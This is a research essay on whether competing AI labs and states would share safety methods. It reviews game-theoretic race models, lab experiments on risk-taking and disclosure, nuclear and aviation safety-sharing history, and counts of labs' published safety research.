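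In Gan's model, even partial openness slows labs down. If a head start did half as much to improve a lab's odds, the labs would spend about 8% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. Publishing most findings after a short delay might have a similar effect, but the calculation changes only the value of a head start and doesn't model the delay itself. It also leaves out rivals that read what others publish but contribute nothing.

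Those rivals can bring back Bostrom's problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's findings. If the leader pauses, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. A leader whose knowledge spreads quickly can therefore pause for longer than its lead suggests, but the follower would need even longer if the leader's findings spread more slowly from the start. Openness can thus slow the participating labs while reducing the time they have before an outsider overtakes them.

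### Hidden progress

Each of these arrangements is harder to sustain if developers can advance in secret. In the bargain Stafford and Trager describe, the laggard might accept the leader's knowledge but secretly continue its research. They find that this temptation sometimes prevents a deal. But even if the leader can't see the laggard's research at all, a deal is possible when the breakthrough is far off or when accidents are likely or very harmful. Secret research still costs money, and an accident would reveal it.

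The leader can cheat too, by hiding its discoveries. The laggard then can't insist on receiving something each time the leader makes progress, so the two sides agree on a fixed schedule instead, such as one piece of knowledge every few periods. This can also work, but after a run of failed research, an honest leader may have nothing new to hand over when a transfer is due. The laggard can't tell this from cheating, so the deal ends.

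Fudenberg and Koh consider labs that develop models internally for some time before releasing them. A lab that secretly races for a period L builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and the rival can't undo it afterwards. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if L is below a certain limit. When the danger is high enough, pacing can survive for any L, because even an undetected lead isn't worth the risk.

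Sharing safety research could make such secrecy easier to tolerate, because a lab gains less ground by cheating when the threshold rises faster. In the example with a disaster rate of 0.6 and the discount rate again at 3, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 roughly triples the longest delay at which pacing can survive. At 0.7, pacing can survive any delay. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, however fast the threshold rises. If two firms are level and one is certain to race, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down, so it may as well race too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress.

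In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote remarks from January 2026 in which the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both favoured slowing down if their competitors did the same. They study firms that can permanently stop developing but learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. Better monitoring doesn't always help at first. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither can expect its own stop to make the other stop in time. If they learn of it sooner, each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped.

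The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how strongly each firm believes that its rival is rational rather than a firm that would never stop. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. When it is moderate, they might stop immediately or never stop. Faster detection can then do harm, because it reduces what a firm loses by waiting for confirmation and so gives each firm a reason not to stop first. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. A modest improvement in monitoring between labs that only partly trust each other could therefore make a pause less likely.

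An agreement may also become harder to keep the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers two countries that pause capability research while their stocks of computing power continue to grow. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that cheats can advance, and the less time the other has to respond. A follower that cheats could catch the paused leader in 12 months at the start of the pause, but in 5.7 months after two years. A shorter warning time requires more intensive monitoring, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's value to one of the countries.

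In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If the countries also commit to matching amounts of safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last 25.5 months, because cooperation is worth more and cheating is less tempting. Halving the cost of monitoring has a larger effect, extending the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents an agreement from starting. These figures depend on assumed gains and losses for each country, so comparing them is more informative than any single figure.

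The cost of monitoring in this example includes only the resources it uses. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state's security. AI labs have a similar problem. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a lab isn't secretly racing may also learn how its best models work, and if the inspector works for a rival, monitoring leaks capabilities to that rival.

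## Experiments on rivalry, disclosure and shared loss

The experiments most relevant to these models each cover only part of the problem, such as a race in which moving faster is riskier, competitors who can see each other's work, or a loss that falls on a whole group.

### A race in which only the winner can lose

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split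 the prize.

The winner then risked losing everything it had earned in the race. This risk was proportional to its share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no risk of its own and lost nothing if the winner had a setback.

The table covers the choices of 338 players from the second round onwards. The last column multiplies the first two.

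| Maximum risk | Share of choices that were unsafe | Risk to a winner who chose like the average player |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 6% |
| 60% | 56% | 33% |
| 90% | 56% | 51% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. The payoffs may explain why. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays safe, one unsafe choice is enough to win. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that choice carries only a 10% risk, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 units to 99.

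Each unsafe choice was far less dangerous for players in the 10% group than for those in the 60% group, as if they had a much safer method. They made unsafe choices more often, but this offset only about 3% of the reduction in risk, whereas developers in the simple calculation of risk compensation cancelled the whole gain. However, these players had only one risky option, so they couldn't respond by building something more dangerous. The comparison is also imperfect because Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 34% in the other two groups.

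Players seemed to respond more to their opponents than to the level of risk. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. But some of this difference may have arisen because certain pairs were more reckless throughout. An analysis that allowed for differences between pairs found a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.057).

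The evidence that falling behind makes players less careful is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 34% in one analysis (p = 0.048) and 27% in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated odds of another fell as they got further behind. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these comparisons. Earlier research they review does show that people in contests often take more risk when they are unlikely to win.

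Even if the effect is real, it may not come from a wish to catch up. A player who expected to lose could take the extra 1.4 units per round without risk. A lagging AI developer would still face a risk if its own accident could ruin it. The experiment also gave players no selfish reason to want a safer rival, so it can't show whether a shared loss would lead them to help a rival.

### Publishing work in progress

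Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, studied what competitors do when they can see each other's work. They recruited 733 people through TopCoder, a competitive programming platform, for a two-week contest to write software that analyses genetic sequences. The problem came from Harvard Medical School. An automated system scored each program on accuracy and speed.

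Boudreau and Lakhani divided the participants at random into three groups of equal skill. In one group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. In another, everyone in the group could see each program as soon as its author submitted it. In the third, the code became visible after the first week. Each group competed for $2,000. Where code was visible from the start, half the money went to people whose earlier work the top five said they had used.

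| | Code visible at the end | Code visible after one week | Code visible immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score that the top tenth reached | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Participants who had to publish their code immediately reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14 when code stayed secret until the end. Together with the lower participation, this suggests that total effort fell by about half. Boudreau and Lakhani describe the fall in participation, from 46 people to 33, as statistically significant, but a simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.11. The fall in submissions is much clearer, though it may partly reflect people holding programs back so that rivals couldn't copy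 them, or needing less trial and error.

Despite the lower effort, the best score was 41% higher under immediate publication. Of the 33 people who submitted programs under immediate publication, 30 had looked at other people's code, and they opened 34 programs each on average. The gain in the best score is closer to the result of the small model of free riding than to that of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, in which free riding cancelled the whole benefit of a full spillover.

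But the gains went mostly to the strongest participants. The median score was no higher with immediate publication than with secrecy, even though anyone could open the leading program with a click. Some people had presumably stopped before the best solutions appeared. A similar pattern in an AI race would be a problem if the least careful lab causes most of the danger, because publishing a method could improve practices at the best labs but do little for the labs that most need to improve.

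Immediate publication also led people to converge on the same approaches, which was efficient because those approaches were good. In safety research, convergence could increase the danger Bostrom described, in which every lab relies on a method with the same hidden flaw. Waiting a week before publishing preserved most of the variety and participation and still produced a better top score than secrecy did.

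Boudreau and Lakhani tested each rule on only one group, so a few exceptional programmers could have affected the comparison. They also made publication compulsory and paid people for earlier contributions, so the results are better evidence of what happens once competitors have agreed to share than of whether they would choose to. Nobody in the contest could be harmed by a rival's bad program.

### Avoiding a loss that everyone shares

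Climate researchers have studied shared losses by asking groups to pay together to avoid a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15.

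The threshold was 150 chips for some groups. For others, the computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150, only after everyone had contributed. Students first announced how much they planned to give, but could then give less.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
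| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sudden collapse when the range became wider than about 16 chips. Suppose a group has contributed just enough to be completely safe. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, the chip's €1 price minus the €0.05 the student would have got back from contributing it. If the range is 10 chips wide, holding it back adds 10 percentage points to the risk of losing €15, an expected cost of €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the added risk is only 5 points and the expected cost is €0.75, so the student gains by holding back and the group faces a prisoner's dilemma.

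AI developers rarely know exactly how much precaution is enough. Research that locates the danger more precisely could make them more careful, even if it didn't directly make any system safer, because each developer could see that its own precautions were needed. Shared tests for dangerous behaviour might do this. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, groups still failed when the range of possible thresholds was 20 chips wide instead of 100, so a modest reduction in uncertainty may achieve little. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly where the safety threshold is, which probably makes pacing look easier than it would be in practice.

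A larger loss should make cooperation easier to sustain. By the same calculation, groups could have tolerated a range of about 32 chips if each student had stood to lose €30. Uncertainty about the size of the loss seems to matter less. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups could still cooperate without knowing how bad the disaster would be, as long as they knew where the threshold was.

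Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether better information can help an initially uncertain group avoid a shared loss. They used a version of a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Six players each receive $40 and contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If their total contributions fall short of a threshold, each player loses 90% of their remaining money.

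The experiment had 240 participants, with ten groups in each condition. When groups knew that the threshold was $120, 90% reached it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30% contributed as much as $120. Some groups learnt halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132, and 70% of them reached $120. With so few groups, the improvement on 30% was not statistically significant, but contributions in the second half of the game did rise significantly. A vaguer warning, that the threshold was between $84 and $156, had little effect.

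Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe. A lab that publishes evidence of danger late in a race might similarly persuade its rivals to take more care, but not enough.

Promises can also help when players are unequal. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which three poor players had to contribute the maximum in the first three rounds while three rich players gave nothing. The rich players went on giving less, but groups were much more likely to avoid disaster if everyone could announce their plans. The rich players used the announcements to signal that they would make up the difference, and the poor players trusted them.

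In these climate games, players keep more money by contributing less, but nobody wins a prize for having more than the others. The games show that people will often give something up to avoid a shared loss, but they don't test whether people would still do so if it helped a rival win.

### How far the results apply to firms and states

A student in Barrett and Dannenberg's game could lose only €15 that the experimenters had provided. Such games can't show how a company's board would weigh a small chance of ruin, or how a government would weigh national survival. The players were also mostly anonymous strangers who would not deal with each other again, while AI labs have reputations to protect and employ people who have worked for their rivals.

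It is unclear whether real developers would cooperate more or less than the players did. In the groups facing a prisoner's dilemma, students gave some chips where purely self-interested players would have given none, partly because they lost so little by giving the first ten. Managers who answer to shareholders may be less generous, but they have longer to think, can take expert advice and can sign contracts.

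Experiments are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how often firms will cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg's students behaved very differently on either side of the predicted dividing line, which is good evidence that the incentive matters but doesn't show that 80% of industries would avoid disaster if they knew where the threshold was. Boudreau and Lakhani's contest is closer to real research because it lasted two weeks and 44% of those who signed up were professionals, but participants competed as individuals for at most a few hundred dollars a week.

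### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment in which players in a race could give each other a method that lowers a shared risk. The closest experiment is in *Luring others into climate action* (Bosetti, Heugues and Tavoni, 2017), where groups faced a common catastrophe. Some players could lead by investing in a clean technology that paid less, but they couldn't prevent the catastrophe without help from those who moved later. Bosetti and colleagues varied how much the gains from leading spread to the other players.

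In one experimental game, a sizeable group of early investors in a technology was more likely to form when its members kept the benefits, but spillovers could encourage others to adopt the technology later. Sharing safety methods poses a similar problem, although in the game the experimenters set the size of the spillovers and the players were not racing for a prize.

A simple experiment could fill the gap. Two players would start with 100 units each and compete for another 100. The winner's technology would have a 60% chance of causing a disaster that wiped out both players' money. One player, chosen at random, would receive a method that cut this risk to 30% and could keep it or share it. The experimenters would set how much sharing reduced that player's chance of winning. By the publishing condition, a selfish player in an even race should share if the reduction is less than about 21 percentage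 points. The experimenters could test this with reductions of 0, 10 and 30 points.

In a second version, a disaster would wipe out only the winner's money. A selfish player would then gain nothing by making its rival safer, so comparing the two versions would show how much sharing comes from the common loss and how much from generosity.

The experimenters could measure risk compensation by letting the recipient choose between a slow system and a faster, more dangerous one after learning whether it had the method. If the recipient used the method to go faster until its risk was back at 60%, a selfish player would have no reason to share it. The experimenters should also include pairs in which the computer gives both players the method, because a player who receives it as a gift may be more careful out of gratitude. They could test for free riding by making players pay to search for methods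 and telling some pairs in advance that they would have to share whatever they found.

Such an experiment would need many more groups than the climate games had. The experimenters would need about 90 pairs under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sharing from 50% to 70%. Recruiting that many people is affordable online, where Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471. A smaller version with staff from competing AI labs would be harder to arrange, but could show whether people who know the industry make the same choices.

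## How nuclear rivals and plant operators shared safety methods

Nuclear powers and the companies that run nuclear plants have had far more at stake than the players in an experiment when deciding whether to share safety methods. They have shared locks for warheads, reports of failures at power plants, and peaceful reactor technology.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right number. The United States developed these locks because it had stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. At one European base, American inspectors found an allied aircraft ready for take-off with working nuclear bombs on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, where the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

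In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, planned to fit bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles with an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. Other weapons would get a combination lock covering the socket for an arming plug. The programme would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. Wiesner thought the locks would probably stop a disturbed person and would deter troops from firing without orders, but they couldn't fully protect a weapon that a foreign power had seized.

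Wiesner also argued that the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that simple methods are also easier to share. A state can describe a simple method, and a competent recipient can build its own version. A complex method involves tacit knowledge, so experts from both sides have to work closely together, which requires trust and gives each side more chances to learn the other's secrets.

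The early locks were simple enough to describe in public. In December 1962, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, talked about them in a speech at the University of Michigan, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear. The United States gave away very little, because the Soviet Union already had the bomb and a lock would not make its weapons more powerful.

It is much less clear that the gesture made Soviet weapons safer. By one account, American officials approached the Soviet Union about the locks in 1971 and found it uninterested. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote in *At the Abyss* (2004) that the Soviets relied on people watching other people instead. The memoirs of the Soviet general Anatoli Gribkov imply that the Soviets did have technical controls at some point. If so, they may have developed them without American help.

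Later American locks were harder to share. A skilled technician could have wired around the first ones, so designers put the newer ones deep inside the warhead. Some locks disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes, and some weapons had a protective skin that wrecked the weapon if anyone broke through it. Explaining how to build such a system could reveal how the warhead itself works. Even if the design went to a friendly government, it could also help a thief defeat the lock on a stolen American weapon.

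### Why Russia received more help than Pakistan

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia protect its warheads and the material for making them by supplying armoured blankets for warheads in transit, safer railway wagons and systems for tracking plutonium and uranium. The two countries' weapons scientists already knew each other. They had measured each other's underground nuclear tests in a joint experiment in 1988, and the heads of their laboratories exchanged visits in 1992. This fits Ding's argument that complex help depends on contact between experts, although Russia also badly needed the money, and the American government feared that Russian weapons would be lost or stolen.

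Such contact is easy to lose. Russia ended most of the joint work on nuclear security in 2014, as relations worsened over Ukraine. Siegfried Hecker, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory when the work with Russia began, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to civil nuclear safety and was eager to learn. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear threats. NTI still brings experts from the two countries together, most recently in July 2026.

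The United States had a strong motive to help Pakistan, but there was much less trust between them. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration debated whether to share the locks and decided it could not, according to a 2007 *New York Times* report by David Sanger and William Broad. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) took that report as settling the matter. Sanger and Broad wrote that the law prevented sharing, and that Pakistani officials feared the devices might contain a hidden switch that would let the Americans turn off Pakistan's weapons. A recipient that suspects sabotage may refuse even a free safety device unless it can build the device itself.

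The facts are in dispute, however. Shortly before the *Times* story, the journalist Robert Windrem had reported that the United States secretly gave Pakistani scientists technology and training in 2003 to help them develop their own locks. Windrem told the Columbia Journalism Review that the two countries had held "table top" discussions about the mechanics and logic of the locks. He also argued that a country able to build a nuclear weapon can easily make the locks, so it matters little whether it receives the idea or the device. His argument is plausible for a lock like those of 1962, but less so for a system that has to resist an expert who has the weapon's drawings.

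Pakistan did receive other help. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* estimates that the United States gave it about $100 million in nuclear security training and equipment, roughly 1% of American aid to the country over the same period. Much of it was security equipment, which reveals nothing about how to design a warhead. In the 1990s, a team at the US Air Force's Air Command and Staff College had argued for a broader policy of giving technical help to any country that acquired nuclear weapons, because refusing it left those countries' arsenals less safe and less stable.

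American talks with France show how easily a conversation about safety can become one about capability. *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris* (1971) sets out which safety procedures and systems American officials could discuss with the French, and rules out anything in the most protected categories of nuclear secrets. But in the same decade, American officials also helped France indirectly with its weapons. According to the History News Network, they gave "negative guidance", in which the French described their ideas and the Americans hinted at whether they were on the right track. They did this deliberately, because the Nixon administration wanted France to have a more effective nuclear force. A government that wanted to share only safety methods would still have had to police every such conversation.

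### The fear that safer weapons would be deployed more readily

Ding also discusses a worry that locks could make a nuclear state bolder. In 2007, Pakistan had about 60 warheads and reportedly stored them in pieces, with the nuclear core apart from the explosives and both apart from the missiles (Kerr and Nikitin 2007, *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*). This crude safety method works because several groups have to cooperate before anyone can fire a weapon, and a thief who raids one site gets only part of a bomb. With reliable locks, Pakistan's leaders might have felt able to keep complete weapons on missiles near the Indian border, where a crisis would leave little time to think.

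The Americans had behaved in much the same way. The National Security Archive notes that Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, were so worried about the security of weapons in Europe that they stopped sending more until plans for the locks were under way. The locks then removed a reason to limit deployment. The armed forces had long resisted the locks, but accepted them partly because they would let the forces spread weapons out in a crisis without losing control.

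This risk compensation could cancel the benefit of the locks. But spreading weapons out may make war less likely, because an enemy can't expect to destroy them all in one strike.

### When one plant's accident threatens every operator

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues how dangerous a repeat could be, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

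Later that year, American plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, inspect plants and spread the lessons of incidents. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, gives the fullest account of what followed and draws on well over a hundred interviews. Rees argues, as his title suggests, that the owners cooperated because they believed another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and regulators against every plant, including the well-run ones.

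Plant owners also shared the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance that the plant's owner has bought, the owners of all the other large reactors have to contribute. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that it made the plants one another's insurers. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Although INPO membership was nominally voluntary, it was therefore much harder to give up than a pledge that a company can drop when it becomes inconvenient.

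Besides written advice, INPO's members shared a good deal of tacit knowledge by having experienced operators visit each other's plants and watch how people worked. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session each year in which INPO showed the chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst. The owners feared embarrassment and lawsuits more than competition, because most of them sold electricity in their own region without rivals. Keeping the rankings private made it easier to be frank, but it also meant that people living near the worst plants couldn't see them.

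### Whether nuclear plants became safer

American plants ran far better by most measures after 1979, and no American power reactor has melted down since. Plants produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Industry figures show that automatic emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor a year to fewer than one over the same period. Both figures measure safety only indirectly, since a plant can run smoothly while a rare danger grows unnoticed. But frequent shutdowns are a sign of faulty equipment or operating mistakes, and each one puts some strain on the plant.

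It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits reforms at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, as well as in the industry. The presidential commission on the accident had called for changes in both. Owners also had a commercial reason to run their plants well, because an idle reactor earns nothing.

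Rees's own account suggests that INPO needed the regulator, since peer pressure seems to have worked best when backed by the threat of harsher consequences. For years, INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly told the company's directors that senior management was at fault, and the chief executive soon retired.

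INPO and the NRC together still had a patchy record. In the 1990s, the watchdog group POGO complained in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* that 76 high-priority safety improvements remained undone across at least 62 plants, some of them years after the NRC had declared the issue resolved. The NRC had also not checked 389 improvements that owners said they had made. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's inspections had caught it. This serious failure came after more than twenty years of organised sharing, at the same plant that had provided the lesson that came too late for Three Mile Island.

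Plant operators seem to have kept sharing safety methods after competition arrived. From the late 1990s, many American reactors passed to companies that sold power in open markets. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found no sign that safety got worse at these plants, and some measures improved. But these companies competed mainly on cost, and none could have taken the whole market by running its reactors less carefully.

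### Sharing across borders and between airlines

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 hurt the reputation of nuclear plants with unrelated designs, so even Western operators had a stake in how Soviet operators ran their plants. In 1989, operators met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with members on both sides of the Cold War. WANO copied much of INPO's approach, including visits by teams of operators from other companies.

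WANO had less power than INPO because it had no single regulator or insurance pool behind it. Its limits became clear in 2011, when a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan and three reactors melted down. In 1999, a storm had flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. The French operator then raised its defences. The Japanese operator, a WANO member, could have learned from the flood at Blayais, but nobody made it act, and it left its generators exposed.

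Airlines are a better test of sharing between direct competitors. In 1974, an airliner flew into a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same hill after the same misunderstanding about when to descend. That airline warned its own pilots but not anyone else's. In 1976, NASA began to collect confidential reports from pilots of all airlines, with some protection from punishment for those who admitted honest mistakes. American airlines now also pool data from their flights, with the names removed, so that analysts can spot problems too rare for any one airline to notice. The industry set out in the late 1990s to cut the risk of dying on a commercial flight by 80% within a decade, and reported that it had done so, though new cockpit equipment also contributed. Countries without this kind of open reporting can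 also have strong safety records. Schmidt Sciences, which funds Ding's research, quotes him on the "puzzling finding" that China often leads the world on safety measures in both civil aviation and nuclear power.

### Peaceful technology in return for restraint

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is the largest attempt to trade technology for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. This is close to the bargain that Stafford and Trager model, although the treaty mostly offers reactors, fuel and training, and safety methods are only a small part of the exchange.

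The risk of supplying nuclear technology was clear by 1974, when India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Even a state that stays within an agreement can collect most of what it would need to leave it. A volume by Sokolski, Wohlstetter and colleagues includes a 1976 essay by Albert Wohlstetter whose title warns of "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules", as well as Roberta Wohlstetter's 1978 essay on the Indian test, *The Buddha Smiles*.

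Matthew Fuhrmann tested how general the problem was in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received civil help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. Even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists, raised the risk. Fuhrmann argues that a state with trained people and working reactors can expect to build a bomb more cheaply and quickly, so its leaders are more tempted to try when they feel insecure.

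One difficulty is that a government that already wants a bomb has a strong reason to sign civil agreements first, so the help would be at least partly a result of its ambitions. Another is that "civil help" covers very different kinds of assistance. In a published exchange with Fuhrmann, Matthew Kroenig argued that the danger comes from sensitive assistance, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and that ordinary cooperation does not spread weapons.

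In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a state more able to build weapons, but argues that it also makes the state easier to catch and punish. Foreign suppliers and inspectors are more likely to notice a secret weapons programme, and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. Miller concludes from the historical record that the link between energy programmes and weapons is overstated.

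Fuhrmann and Miller can both be partly right because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements to help, many of which never led to a working power programme, while Miller looks at the programmes themselves. A few trained scientists add to a state's capabilities without giving its suppliers much leverage over it, whereas a large power industry that runs on foreign fuel gives suppliers considerable leverage.

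American policy tries to secure that hold in advance. New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* explains that US law requires partners to accept inspections, guard their material and ask for consent before enriching or reprocessing what the United States supplies. American negotiators also press them to buy fuel on the open market so that they never build the most sensitive plants. Similarly, the provider of a safety method could offer it as a service that can be withdrawn, but that works only if the recipient can't copy the method.

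In 1963, Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today, nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea used civil nuclear technology while it was a member, then announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's bargain was only one cause of restraint, since the United States had promised to protect many of the countries that could have built a bomb.

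### How a race to an unfinished technology differs

The nuclear cases show that even bitter rivals can help make each other safer when a catastrophe would harm them all, but the methods they shared could hardly affect who won. A warhead lock didn't help the Soviet Union catch up with the United States, and most American power companies weren't competing with each other. Airlines do compete, but their market has room for many companies and no single lead is decisive, whereas a lead in a race to build powerful AI might be.

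Warhead locks were also additions to a finished device. Engineers knew what a bomb did and could test whether a lock stopped it. An AI safety method may instead be part of how the system is trained, and one that works on today's model may fail on the next. Such methods could be as hard to pass on as the later locks, although a lab can publish working code that a rival can run without a visit from the people who wrote it.

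RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious lesson from the locks, suggesting that the United States may be wiser to discuss risk management and incident reporting with China than to cooperate on technical work, which could advance Chinese AI. It also notes that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, which is a reason to start before there is anything important to share. The history of nuclear power supports sharing incident reports, since the owner of Davis-Besse could easily have passed on the warning from its plant. But a rival may hear a warning and not act on it, as happened at Fukushima.

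Nuclear operators and airlines could also learn from disasters they survived. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, by Blandford and May, describes Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as sources of invaluable lessons. INPO and WANO were each formed only after one of these accidents. AI developers would have to build similar organizations in response to small incidents, because an accident serious enough to persuade everyone might leave no chance of recovery.

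AI labs may also have much less time. Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962 and expected them to be in place within about two years. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the American defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons in Europe still had no locks, and installing the rest took another two years. A simple device therefore took 14 years to install, even in the country that invented it and on the orders of its president. In Gan's calibration, the whole critical period of a race between AI labs lasts 18 months.

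## What AI developers publish about safety and what they keep back

AI labs share safety methods most visibly by publishing them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, provides the newest count of what labs publish in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. The count covers technical research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI misuse or from misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developer did not intend.

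| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced 114 of the 127 publications. Their combined output rose from 22 in 2023 to 38 in 2025, and would reach 48 in 2026 if they kept up the pace of the first five months. However, the numbers are so small that two or three papers can change a lab's trend, and different people compiled different parts of the list. Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the original, up to July 2025, for his project AI Lab Watch, and the institute's staff then extended it and added five more companies.

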